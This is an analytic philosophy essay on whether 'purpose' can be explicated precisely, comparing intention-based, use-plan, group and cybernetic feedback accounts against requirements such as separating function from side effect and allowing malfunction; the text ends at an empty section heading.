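# Whether "purpose" can be made precise enough for normative claims about systems and agents

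## What people mean by purpose, and what a precise sense must do

A purpose is what something is for, or what someone is trying to bring about, as in "the purpose of this hospital is to cure patients". People ascribe purposes to tools, organs, laws, animals, institutions and whole lives, and often then criticise them, saying that the kettle is broken, the heart is malfunctioning or the police force has failed the city. Whether the criticism follows from the purpose depends on which of several things they mean by "purpose".

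The sentence about the hospital shows how much these meanings can differ. One speaker may mean that the merchant who paid for the building wanted the town's sick cured. Another may mean that the staff work with that aim. A statistician may mean only that most patients who go in ill come out well. A councillor may be setting a standard, by which a hospital that cured hardly anyone would be a bad hospital whatever its founder or staff wanted. Suppose the merchant chiefly wanted beggars off the high street, the staff do want to cure people, and most of the patients are very old and die there in comfort. The sentence is then false about the merchant's aim, true about the staff's and false about the results. None of this settles whether the councillor has the right standard.

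Psychologists have some evidence on which reading comes most naturally. Kelemen (1999) found that children and adults mostly take an object's function to be the activity its designer made it for, which favours the founder. (Preschoolers, unlike adults, also gave functions to tigers and clouds.) But design and present use can differ, and Prinzing and Knobe's *From artifacts to human lives* treats them as separate variables in stories about scalpels, social institutions and human lives, among other things. Joo, Yousif and Knobe also distinguish ascribing a purpose to an object from thinking that the purpose explains the object. For example, the purpose of a hospital in a converted barracks is to cure patients, but that doesn't explain why its walls are a metre thick.

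Attempts to say more exactly what a purpose is fall into five groups:

- An intention is a state of mind in which someone is set on bringing something about. The merchant and the nurses both have purposes of this kind.
- A target is the value that a feedback mechanism works to hold or reach, such as the temperature set on a thermostat.
- A function is what a part or trait is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. Theories differ over what makes this so. On some, the function is a selected effect, one for which natural selection favoured the trait in the past. On others it is a causal role, meaning what the part contributes to some capacity of the whole that contains it.
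- A regular effect is what a thing in fact keeps doing, whatever anyone wanted from it.
- A goal is an outcome towards which behaviour is directed, whether or not any mind represents it. Some theorists credit a thing with whichever goal best explains its behaviour.

The councillor's standard is missing from the list. The open question is whether anything on the list can supply one.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and disagreement about facts

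People who argue over a purpose may be using the word in different senses, which makes it ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the stock example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A word is vague when it is unclear where it stops applying. A man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and according to the encyclopedia's article on vagueness, no amount of analysis or measurement will settle the matter. Other disputes come from a lack of evidence rather than from ambiguity or vagueness. The encyclopedia's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes palaeontologists who wanted more data before deciding whether early dinosaur feathers served for display or for keeping warm, a question they could not answer just by agreeing on what "function" means.

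All of these can arise with the hospital. If one person means what the founder intended and another means the hospital's results, saying so may end the disagreement. If half the doctors aim to cure patients and the other half care mainly about publishing research, it is unclear whether curing is "the staff's aim", and somebody has to decide what counts. Finding out what the merchant really wanted would mean checking the archive.

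"Purpose" has several related senses, a property linguists call polysemy. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, contrasts this with homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form, as with the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. Related senses mislead more easily in an argument because people are less likely to notice a switch between them. For example, a writer can move from what a founder wanted to what an institution does without realizing it.

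The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that broad meanings and multiple meanings are often hard to tell apart. The hospital case counts against the view that "purpose" has a single broad meaning, "what a thing is for", that leaves the details open. "Aunt" does have a broad meaning, which covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. Nobody can deny that a father's sister is an aunt by pointing out that she is not a mother's sister. But someone who knows about the merchant and the beggars can deny that the hospital's purpose is to cure, a colleague who knows the nurses can affirm it, and neither is mistaken.

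### Describing and judging

A descriptive claim is about how things are, such as that the hospital cured 4,000 patients last year. A normative claim is a judgment of something against a standard, such as that the hospital is failing, that it ought to cure more people, or that its lifts are not supposed to stick between floors. The claims about the founder, the staff and the results are descriptive and the councillor's is normative, but all four speakers use the same words. So a person can get others to accept the sentence as a claim about history and then use it to judge the hospital.

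Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (end or purpose), is the explanation of things by the ends they serve. Plato traced the ends in nature to a divine craftsman, while Aristotle placed them within living things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts since Darwin try to make sense of these ends in natural terms.

### Worley's single category

Some writers prefer to combine the senses of purpose rather than separate them. In *The Purpose of Purpose*, Gordon Worley, an essayist on the forum LessWrong, treats purpose, care, concern, meaning, norms and telos as names for one category, the "ground of reasoning". Worley includes care because of the philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose German term *Sorge* also has overtones of worry and loss, and includes norms as the "ought" of morality, ethics and aesthetics.

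Worley distinguishes purposes from desires and goals. A desire is more concrete than a purpose. Someone may want cake, for example, and the purpose behind that desire is to stay alive, which takes calories. A goal, in Worley's narrow sense, is something a person can complete. Living to a hundred is a goal because the person will eventually meet or miss it, whereas caring about staying alive can't be completed. A purpose need not even have an object to achieve. Worley's example is compassion, which is more than any single occasion of feeling it for someone. Worley then defines purpose precisely as feedback that steers towards a target.

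Worley had often used "telos" because it is jargon in English, and an author can redefine jargon with less risk of confusion. For the essay, Worley chose the more familiar "purpose", "trying to favor accessibility over not being misunderstood". The biologist Colin Pittendrigh made the opposite choice in 1958, when he coined "teleonomy" so that biologists could discuss goal-directed systems without invoking Aristotle's final causes.

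The expected misunderstanding arose in a later written dialogue, in *What is “Meaningness”*, between Worley and a correspondent who signs as SpectrumDT. Worley admitted to having "equivocated" by using "purpose" first as an everyday synonym for meaning and then as a term from cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. Worley then said that the ultimate purposes of human beings are survival and reproduction. SpectrumDT disagreed, saying that they had needed some persuasion to agree to one child and cared more about well-being, their own and other people's. Worley answered that the theory concerned the purposes evolution had given people, which they need not feel as drives. The two were applying the word "purpose" by different rules, but they did not disagree about the facts of evolution or of SpectrumDT's life.

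Worley is right that the words in the category are somehow related, as we would expect from polysemy. But treating them as one thing hides the disputed inference from "this is its purpose" to "this is what it ought to do". If norms are just purposes under another description, that inference is assumed without argument.

### Explication

A word with several loose senses can still be given an exact use. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of how to do this. His method, which he called explication, replaces a vague concept with an exact one that does the same job better. One begins informally, by saying which use of the word is at issue and giving clear examples of what it does and does not cover. Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that an ambiguous word must first be narrowed to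 one meaning. One then lays down explicit rules for the new concept.

Carnap judged an explication by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists them as similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity means that the new concept can replace the old one in most cases, although Carnap allowed considerable differences between them. He left exactness partly unexplained, but it mainly requires clear rules for using the concept. A concept is fruitful if people can state many general truths with it. Simplicity matters least and serves mainly to break ties.

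Carnap's stock example is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, but zoologists replaced it with a concept that, in a simplified version, covers only cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates. The new concept is less similar to the everyday one but far more fruitful, and fishmongers could go on using the everyday word. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

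Carnap's work on confirmation is a closer model for "purpose", because there one word needed two replacements. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains, they may mean that H is now likely:

P(H | E) > t

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, and t is some chosen threshold. Or they may mean that E has made H likelier than it was:

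P(H | E) > P(H)

Suppose that a test raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.20, and that the threshold t is 0.9. The test supports the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is still probably wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel had combined several plausible principles about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced the absurdity to mixing principles about being likely with principles about becoming likelier. An argument that starts from a founder's intention and ends with what an institution is failing to do may well mix senses of "purpose" in the same way.

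Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, because rules for a scientific concept don't help a philosopher who is puzzled about an everyday one. Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the looseness of everyday language and disappear once someone states them exactly. Brun argues that an explication must resemble the old concept in the respects that matter for its intended use. He thinks this is all we learn from the botanical concept of a berry, which is useless to a cook because it includes bananas and aubergines but not strawberries. But he grants that Strawson has a point when the everyday concept is itself under study.

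People already criticise hospitals and police forces in terms of what they are for. To address their question, a precise sense of "purpose" would have to support at least some of that criticism. It would then count as fruitful, since Brun includes normative statements among the generalisations that an explication can make possible.

### The four requirements

Carnap's criteria apply to any concept at all. For purpose, and for the criticism people hang on it, four narrower requirements serve here as the test of each sense:

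1. Informed people who have the same facts reach the same verdict about what the purpose is.
2. The sense tells purpose apart from side effect, a result that a thing produces but that is not what it is for.
3. A thing can fail at its purpose and still have it.
4. It is clear what kind of "ought" follows.

No author states these requirements as a set. A sense of "purpose" that fails to meet one of them may still be useful, but it will support fewer claims.

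The demand for agreement adapts Carnap's exactness, which for Brun includes deciding clearly, in as many cases as possible, whether a concept applies. The words "the same facts" exclude disputes like the one over dinosaur feathers, which don't count against the concept. Like exactness, agreement comes in degrees. It is also easy to achieve, so it cannot be the only test. A rule that the purpose of every building is to keep off the rain would produce perfect agreement but no information about hospitals.

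The requirements about side effects and failure are standard aims of theories of biological function. According to the February 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such theories are typically meant to distinguish functions from accidental usefulness, as when a nose holds up a pair of glasses, and to preserve the difference between function and malfunction, where a malfunctioning thing fails to do what it is still for. We need the same distinctions for a hospital. It employs two thousand people, fills a car park and breeds resistant bacteria. Unless some of these are side effects, a hygiene campaign that reduced the bacteria would count as a failure of the hospital. And if a hospital lost the purpose of curing people whenever it stopped curing them, it could not fail at that purpose.

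Not everyone accepts these aims, and the encyclopedia describes them as canonical but not as strict conditions of adequacy. The philosopher Robert Cummins rejects the one about malfunction. On his causal-role theory, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its septum lacks that function. This may be good biology, but anyone who wants to call the heart defective needs a standard from outside the theory.

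The requirement about "ought" comes from the question itself, because people cite purposes to say what should happen. The nearest thing to a source for it is *The Purpose of Purpose*, which treats norms as the moral "ought", but Worley does not ask whether every purpose brings a moral "ought" with it. A rusted thumbscrew, for example, ought to turn when judged as an instrument of torture, but nobody has any reason to oil it.

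## Purpose as what someone intends

The merchant who paid for the hospital and the nurses who work in it have purposes in the most familiar sense, because they mean the hospital to do something. An exact version of this sense is:

X is for P, by person A's intention, if and only if A intends X to bring about P.

The definition has to mention A because two people can intend different things for the same object.

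The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished three aspects of intention, which *Intention in Action* illustrates with a trip to Glasgow. A person who means to go tomorrow but has done nothing about it has a bare intention. A person who buys a ticket, and not by accident, acts intentionally. They may also buy it with the further intention of getting to Glasgow. When people ask what the ticket is for, they are asking about this further intention.

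### One person's means and ends

Suppose a man intends to be in Glasgow by noon and believes that only the seven o'clock train will get him there, but has no intention of catching it. Something has gone wrong, however good or silly his reason for going. The rule he breaks is the instrumental requirement. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, formulates it for a person N at a given time. In slightly shortened form:

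Rationality requires of N that, if N intends an end e, believes that e will come about only if a means m does, and believes that m will come about only if N intends it, then N intends m.

In Broome's example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at 10.00 and believes she will catch it only if she is awake at 6.00. Normally she must then intend to be awake at 6.00. The third condition allows for an exception. If she is getting up at 5.00 to feed the corgis, she expects to be awake at 6.00 anyway and need not intend it.

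The requirement applies to the whole "if ... then" sentence, and a good deal depends on this. Schroeder (2004), in *The scope of instrumental reason*, sets out two ways to read the claim that you ought to take the means to your ends. With O for "it ought to be that", E for having the end and M for taking the means, they are:

Narrow scope: if E, then O(M)

Wide scope: O(if E, then M)

On the narrow reading, anyone who has the end ought to take the means. On the wide reading, a person ought not to have the end without taking the means, so they can comply either by taking the means or by giving up the end. Broome's formula also includes beliefs, which adds a third way to comply, to stop believing that the means is necessary.

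The two readings give different results when the end is wicked. In an example from *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*, you want to poison your wealthy aunt, who has left you all her money, and the way to do it is with cyanide. On the narrow reading, it follows that you ought to give her cyanide, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection, because the intention would create its own "ought". Broome, who credits the point to Michael Bratman, adds that the objection also works when the end is merely pointless, since adopting a pointless end doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue it. On the wide reading, a poisoner who won't buy cyanide is incoherent, but can fix that by giving up the aim of poisoning the aunt.

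Joseph Raz, whose paper Broome was answering, doubted that the wide reading escapes the objection. If you have a reason not to combine the end with a failure to take the means, you can comply by giving up the end or by taking the means. Raz concluded that you have a reason to do each, including buying the cyanide. He therefore denied that the requirements of rationality always give us reasons to comply with them, although we have reason to be rational people in general. Broome rejects the inference from a reason to do one of two things to a reason to do each. You have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch on the table or by killing yourself, but you have no reason at all to kill yourself.

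Raz could accept that there is such a reason and say that it only sounds odd because other reasons far outweigh it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* points out that a defender of the wide reading could then say the same about the cyanide, and Raz's objection would no longer count against that reading.

The encyclopedia also describes a harder case. A politician intends to stay in power, believes that this requires killing a rival, and can't give up the intention or the belief. The politician can then satisfy the wide requirement only by intending the killing. If we ought to take any necessary means to what we ought to do, the politician ought to intend to kill. One response denies that "ought" always passes from ends to means. Bratman instead argues that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that people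 who can't revise an end aren't governing themselves in that area. John Brunero replies that a person who doesn't know the end is fixed, and who thinks carefully before choosing the means, seems to be self-governing.

Another objection is that the wide reading treats the three ways out as equally rational. Talking yourself out of the belief that the rival stands in your way seems less rational than giving up your ambition. Schroeder and other critics raise this objection, and the debate continues.

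Broome, Raz, Bratman and Jay Wallace all agree on the point that matters for purpose, which is that having an end doesn't by itself give you a reason to pursue it. Broome leaves open whether we have a reason to be coherent on each occasion, and says his own earlier use of "ought" for requirements of coherence was careless. He distinguishes two things people mean by calling a requirement normative. They may mean that it sets a standard of correctness, as convention does when it requires you to shake hands with the right hand; an "ought" of this kind is standard-relative. Or they may mean that you have reason to comply with it, in which case the "ought" is authoritative. "You ought to use cyanide" is at most standard-relative, like a remark about which poison works.

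### The hammer and the doorstop

The instrumental requirement applies to people, and a hammer can't be irrational. Even so, people call a hammer with a loose head faulty. On the definition above, they are judging it by what somebody intends it to do. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, calls such purposes extrinsic, because a knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, whereas an organism appears to pursue its own growth and survival through its own activity.

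Makers and users don't always intend the same thing. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a hammer whose owner starts using it only as a doorstop. Steve thinks there is no deep fact about whether it is still for pounding nails, and that the answer depends on our intentions. Ramana disagrees because something about how the hammer's matter is arranged makes it good for pounding nails, whatever anyone intends. Ramana accepts that by the same reasoning it always had the doorstop function too.

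Ramana is right that some objects suit a use better than others, and that this is a fact about the objects. But a hammer also suits cracking walnuts, holding down papers and breaking windows. If suitability were enough, the hammer would have so many purposes that hardly anything it did would be a side effect. Intentions give a much shorter list: the maker intended the hammer for pounding nails, and the owner intends it for holding the door. If the head works loose, it is a bad hammer but still as good a doorstop as before, and the only remaining disagreement is over whose standard to use.

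Some philosophers hold that any intention of a designer or user is enough to give a thing a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander holds that a thing has a function if its designer believes or hopes it will have some effect and chooses it for that effect. On this view, someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel that function. This can't be quite right. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga imagines sitting in the living room and deciding that the Eiffel Tower is for birds to nest in. The tower does not acquire that function, because the person deciding has no control over it. The control can be slight, however. If you know that your neighbour is allergic to some plants that grow wild in your garden, and you leave them uncut for that reason, Artiga thinks you have given them the function of annoying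 the neighbour.

The designer's intention doesn't always determine what a thing is for. Spencer Silver was trying to make a super-strong glue when he invented the adhesive used on Post-it notes, but nobody thinks a Post-it note is failing when it peels off.

### Use plans and their critics

The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas have a more careful theory, which starts from what people do with objects. A use plan is a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that involves handling one or more objects. To make coffee, for example, you put water in the pot, fill the filter with grounds and so on. Designing something means, above all, working out a use plan and telling other people about it. *Use plans* explains that we can then judge the plan by the standards of practical rationality, particularly whether it is effective and efficient.

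Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, define when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an object. The ascription is always relative to a use plan and to an account, meaning whatever the person can offer as justification. There are three conditions, whose initials give the theory its name, ICE:

- Intention: the person believes that the object has a certain capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
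- Causal role: the person can justify these beliefs from the account.
- Evolution: the person has passed on the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

The owner of the hammer can meet all three conditions. She believes it is heavy enough to hold the door open, she has tried it, and she has told her family to leave it there. So she is justified in saying it is for holding the door open, relative to her plan, while a carpenter is justified in saying it is for pounding nails, relative to a different plan. Oddly, if she had told nobody, the evolution condition would fail and she would not be justified, even though the hammer would still hold the door open.

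Houkes and Vermaas accept this relativity. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose for a headache and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day to prevent clots. But they limit the relativity with the idea of proper use, which means carrying out a plan that society has institutionalised, usually because recognised designers made the plan and passed it on. A screwdriver isn't a paint-can opener, even though people sometimes use it as one. Pollution and noise are not among a car's functions, since no designer selected the car to play those roles in a plan. Roughly, a thing malfunctions when its proper use turns out to be ineffective, as when the head of a new hammer flies off at the first swing.

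On this theory the hammer is properly for pounding nails. But the theory decides between the maker and the owner by society's recognition, which isn't an intention of either. Scheele's *Social Norms in Artefact Use* (2006) similarly argues that proper functions give people "institutional reasons" to use things in certain ways. Manufacturers rely on something like this when their warranties cover only damage that occurs in proper use.

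Beth Preston has made the best-known case against basing functions on intentions. In *Of marigold beer* (2003), she argues that intention-based theories, including Vermaas and Houkes's own, fail the first condition that Vermaas and Houkes set for any theory of artefact function. The general difficulty is separating a thing's proper function from the other uses people find for it. Preston's example is a plate, whose proper function is to hold food but which works just as well under a potted plant, or in a stack that presses the water out of tofu. If intentions are the only source of functions, the gardener's intention seems to count as much as the potter's, unless we can find some relevant difference between them.

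Preston also points out that people's intentions depend on their culture. Potters intend to make plates because their culture already has plates, and nobody in a culture without potted plants could intend to use a plate as a plant saucer. On her view, it makes no sense to ask whether the human purpose or the proper function came first, because a single social process reproduces both. Her own theory therefore bases proper functions on history. A plate is for holding food because earlier plates held food, which led people to keep making them.

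The point about culture seems true, but it is less damaging than the one about proper use. The potter learned from others what plates are for, but still intends this plate to hold food. Preston's theory also has trouble explaining the purpose of things that have never worked, which intentions explain well. When Gideon Sundback made his first zip, there was no history of zips that had fastened clothes. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, has never protected anyone from the evil eye. Yet it is natural to say that both were for something, and that an early zip that kept coming apart was failing.

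Artiga tries to do justice to both sides. On his theory, an effect F of an object is a paradigm case of artefact function when two things hold:

1. The object belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because things of that type did F.
2. Some agent with control over the object designs it, produces it or intends to use it for doing F.

An object that meets only one of these conditions can still have a function, but a marginal one. A hammer used for pounding nails meets both. An object meant to protect against the evil eye meets only the second. A totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, without anyone intending or noticing it, meets only the first.

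This gives a sensible answer about the doorstop. Pounding nails remains the hammer's central function, because hammers have a long history of it and the maker intended it, while holding the door is marginal. That doesn't necessarily mean the owner is making a mistake, since a function's being central doesn't settle whether anyone should care about it. The totem pole also shows how far the theory has moved from the definition above, because the theory allows a function that nobody intends.

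### Purposes of groups

The definition mentions a single person, but most of the purposes people argue about belong to groups. This is no trouble when the members agree. Money is a medium of exchange, according to the philosopher John Searle, because people collectively accept it as one. Legislatures are harder. Suppose that three legislators all vote to build a railway, but rank its possible aims differently:

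| Legislator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | jobs | travel | climate |
| Ben | travel | climate | jobs |
| Cleo | climate | jobs | travel |

Majority preference doesn't settle what the railway is mainly for. Ana and Cleo prefer jobs to travel, Ana and Ben prefer travel to climate, and Ben and Cleo prefer climate to jobs. So whichever aim we name, two of the three legislators prefer a different one.

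This is Condorcet's paradox, which Ingham (2013) defines as the absence of a Condorcet winner, an option that does at least as well as every other in a head-to-head vote. Ingham's example is a war. One group would rather escalate it than end it, but would rather end it than continue the present half-measures. The doves want to end it but prefer half-measures to escalation. The centrists favor half-measures but would rather escalate than leave. If each pair of these groups makes up a majority, then whatever the government does, a majority will think it should have done something else.

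The chair of the legislature can exploit this by choosing the order of the votes. If the legislators vote on two aims and then set the winner against the third, the aim left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if they begin with jobs against travel, climate wins. Any voting rule that treats the legislators alike and the aims alike must leave all three aims tied, because each is ranked first once, second once and third once. Some legal theorists have concluded from results like this that no legislature has a coherent intention.

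People have had much the same argument online about California's high-speed railway. One suspected that it was mostly a jobs programme and asked whether its designer was the state legislature or the administrators who run it. Someone replied that the railway clearly has no single purpose. They argued that it is a mistake to ask for the purpose of a compromise among many people, because there is no canonical way to combine what they want, and that we would do better to drop the word. Another comment was that "purpose" can describe several things at once.

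The three legislators support the claim that there is no canonical way to combine members' intentions into a group's. They don't show that groups never have a main purpose. If Cleo instead ranked jobs first, climate second and travel third, the paradox would disappear, because jobs would beat each of the other aims by two votes to one. Nor do they show that the railway has no purpose. Ana intends it mainly for jobs, Ben for travel and Cleo for climate, but there is no fact about which of these purposes is the legislature's.

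A group can supply that fact by adopting a procedure. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms its attitudes in an organised way and keeps them consistent. Simple voting may not be enough for this. Suppose the legislators vote separately on whether the railway would cut emissions, whether cutting emissions is worth the money, and whether to build. Ana says yes to all three. Ben says yes only to the first and Cleo only to the second, so both vote against building. The legislature has now decided that the railway would cut emissions, that this is worth the money, and that it won't build it. It can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and letting the answers settle the third, in which case it builds the railway.

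The group then has a view that we can't infer from what most of its members think about building. But Ben can defeat the procedure by pretending to believe that the railway won't cut emissions. And a legislature can write "climate" into the preamble of a law that most of its members support for the sake of jobs. The procedure determines the purpose the group has adopted, which may not be what any member is trying to achieve.

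Seumas Miller looks for group purposes in what the members do together. According to Miller (2009), all social institutions exist to realise collective ends, and indeed to produce collective goods. Miller (2014), in *Joint actions, social institutions and collective goods*, includes among these goods the fulfilment of moral rights that many people hold, such as the right to security for police organisations and the right to education for universities. This would explain why we can say that a corrupt police force is failing even if every officer is out for bribes, but it does so by bringing in a moral standard. If the officers all intend to collect bribes and none intends to protect anybody, their intentions don't make protection the purpose of the force. Protection may still be what the legislature intended when it set up the force, or what the force morally ought to provide, and those are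 different grounds for complaint.

### Foreseen results

Ana, Ben and Cleo all know that the railway will be noisy. Do they also intend the noise? If everything people foresee counted as intended, this sense of purpose could not exclude predictable side effects.

The example of the Queen and her corgis suggests why it doesn't. She knows that getting up at 5.00 will leave her awake at 6.00, but being awake then is a side effect of feeding the dogs, and she need not intend it. The instrumental requirement also suggests a test. If she intended to be awake at 6.00 and began to suspect that she would doze off, she would have to intend some means of preventing it, such as setting an alarm, or give up the intention. If she only expected to be awake, she could revise her expectation. Similarly, if an engineer found a way to make the trains silent, the legislators would do nothing to restore the noise.

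The test works less well when a result lies very close to the means. Suppose the route runs through a street of houses and the legislators decide to clear it. They certainly intend the families to leave. They could say that they don't intend anyone to be homeless, since they would be delighted if every family found another home. They might also say that they don't intend to destroy the houses, only to have flat ground where the houses stand. By describing an intention narrowly enough, someone can make almost any unwelcome result look like a side effect. Everyday usage isn't much help, because experiments have found that people's readiness to call a foreseen result intentional depends partly on whether they think it bad.

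### How intention meets the four requirements

When purpose means what one person intends, people who have the same facts will mostly agree on it, because an intention is a fact about that person, even if the evidence for it is sometimes poor. They will agree on an artefact's purpose only after they specify whose intention they mean. If a group has no procedure for combining its members' rankings, people may know every member's ranking and still find no group intention to agree on.

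In ordinary cases, this sense separates purposes from side effects, even foreseen ones, but it gives uncertain answers in cases like the demolished street. It also allows a thing to fail at its purpose every time, since a zip that has never held can still be for holding clothes together. But the purpose lasts only as long as the intention. If the owner of a broken hammer no longer wants to drive nails, the hammer isn't failing at anything she wants from it, and she can complain only that it doesn't do what its maker intended.

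An intention supports two "ought" claims. In the standard-relative sense, the object ought to do what someone intends it to do. That person ought to take the means necessary to their end, or else give up the end or the belief that those means are necessary. Neither claim implies that anyone has reason to want the result.

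## Purpose as feedback towards a target

A thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature even after the person who set it has moved out. It has no intentions, and perhaps nobody now intends anything for it, yet its behaviour looks directed. It turns the heating on when the room cools, whatever the cause, and off when the room is warm again. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known attempt to define purpose by this kind of behaviour.

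Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their article grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between an actual state and an intended one.

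### From behaviour to negative feedback

Rosenblueth and his co-authors first define behaviour as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that is detectable from outside. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy for it, and otherwise passive. A thrown object behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which steers but takes its energy from the air.

Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they mean a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. All other active behaviour is purposeless, or random. They apply the definition to four machines:

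- A roulette wheel is purposeless, and its designers meant it to be.
- A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't lead to any particular final condition.
- A gun can serve somebody's purpose, but people can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to what it does.
- A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful.

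Purpose in this sense is very different from intention. Makers intend the clock and the gun for some use, but neither behaves purposefully.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that its definition, which relies on the words "may be interpreted", is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". The paper keeps the concept on the grounds that it is useful and that the purpose of a person's voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that result, not a series of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically.

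"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a term narrower than "purposeful". It calls purposeful behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the current error, measured against the goal, governs what the thing does next. A torpedo that keeps listening for a ship and correcting its course behaves teleologically. A snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before the snake could correct it. The paper is not quite consistent here, since it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The procedure resembles Carnap's explication, in that "teleological" gets an explicit rule while the everyday word "purposeful" stays loose.

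The rule also answers an old objection to teleology, that it makes a future event the cause of a present one. The torpedo's present error steers it, and the future explosion has no effect on its course.

### A thermostat that reads two degrees high

Engineers write the error as:

e = r − m

Here r is the target, which they call the reference, m is the measured value and e is the error. A sensor supplies m, a comparator subtracts it from r, and an effector, such as a boiler, acts on the world in whichever direction shrinks e.

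Suppose that someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads 2 degrees high. If T is the real temperature of the room, then m = T + 2, and so:

e = 20 − (T + 2) = 18 − T

The heating runs whenever e is above zero, which happens when the room is colder than 18 degrees. The room therefore stays at about 18 degrees while the thermostat reads 20.

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 18 degrees while reading 20. If its goal is a reading of 20 or a room at 18, it is reaching that goal. Something has gone wrong only if its goal is a room at 20.

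An experiment can show whether the loop's target is a sensor reading of 20 or a room temperature of 18. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the reading shoots up and the heating stays off, even as the room cools to 15 and then to 10. According to *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on control theory, a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. So the loop's target is a reading of 20, and the room normally stays at 18 only because this sensor reads 20 at that temperature.

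If a thermostat set to "20" holds a room at 18 degrees, no experiment on its feedback loop will reveal a goal of 20, because the loop's error is zero at 18. The fault need not lie in any working part. Two thermostats could have identical metal strips, springs and switches, and both could hold their rooms at 18 when their dials are turned to the same position. But suppose the factory has printed "18" at that position on one dial and "20" on the other. Only the thermostat marked "20" is faulty, although the two loops are identical, so the standard comes from the people who print the dials and the people who read them.

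Widening the loop to include the householder moves the same problem up a level. In this larger loop, a cold room does count as an error, because she feels chilly and turns the dial up to 22, which brings the room to 20. The engineer William Powers developed a theory of behaviour along these lines, in which a person consists of many levels of control and the higher loops set targets for the lower ones. But a woman with a fever may shiver in a room at 20 and keep turning the dial up until the room is at 26. Her larger loop is then reaching its target, so anyone who says that the room is too hot is again using a standard from outside the loop.

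### Finding the purpose in the machine

Richard Kennaway, in a comment on Nora Ammann's *On the nature of purpose* (2021), defines purpose as "the reference input of a control system", which is r in the equation. Kennaway grants that the designer wanted the thermostat to hold a room's temperature steady, but thinks that once someone has made and installed it, the purpose is physically present in the thermostat. The definition also covers parts of control systems, such as a heart, which the system makes beat faster or slower as the body needs more or less oxygen. A random rock belongs to no control system, so it has no purpose.

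This view is attractive because an engineer could open the thermostat and point at its purpose, the reference setting. But the setting alone doesn't specify which quantity it is a target for. Kennaway describes the thermostat as sensing the actual temperature and keeping it close to the reference, which is accurate only if the sensor is. If the sensor reads high, a reference of 20 could mean 20 degrees in the room or a reading of 20 on the sensor. The designer's purpose would settle which, but then the purpose physically present in the thermostat isn't enough to specify the target.

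Worley goes further in *The Purpose of Purpose* and claims that purpose and feedback are the same thing. As evidence, Worley says that we can use feedback to model whatever seems to have a purpose, though this sometimes requires "stepping up a level". For example, a spoon contains no feedback loop, but the person who made it was in one while working the material to serve an end. A machine-learning model that only passes signals forward contains no feedback loop either, but its training used feedback.

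The spoon example doesn't support the claim very well. The carver's feedback loop steered a knife until the wood had a certain shape, and then it stopped. It also made the shavings on the floor, which aren't for anything. Worley could answer that the carver was steering towards the spoon and not the shavings. That is true, but a spoon-shaped piece of wood is for soup rather than for display only because of what the carver or somebody else wanted to do with it. And if we may always look for feedback in whatever produced an object, it is hard to think of a case that would count against the theory, since most objects have some feedback in their history.

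### Taylor's exchange with the cyberneticians

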